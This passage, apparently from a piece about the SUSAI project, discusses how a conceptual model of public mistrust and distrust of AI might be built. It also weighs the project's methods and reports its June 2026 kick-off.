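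The question also requires finer distinctions than a low score on a trust questionnaire can provide, since someone may give a low score because she thinks the system will harm her, because she has not made up her mind, or because she does not regard software as something one can trust at all. Hannibal's university profile describes her interest as "(mis/dis)trust", which suggests that she distinguishes mistrust from distrust. Many writers use "distrust" for a settled judgement that someone is untrustworthy and "mistrust" for a more general doubt, but usage varies. A conceptual model would have to specify how the two differ and how each relates to an absence of trust.

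The methods suit this aim because a literature review can show where researchers use the same word for different things, and experts can say which distinctions they find useful. But neither method involves asking members of the public why they avoid AI. If the model is meant to describe everyday mistrust, researchers will eventually need to test it with people who mistrust AI.

The SUSAI team held its first meeting on 2 June 2026, according to EXDIGIT's *Kick off for the Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence (SUSAI) project* (2026). The project has no published results yet.
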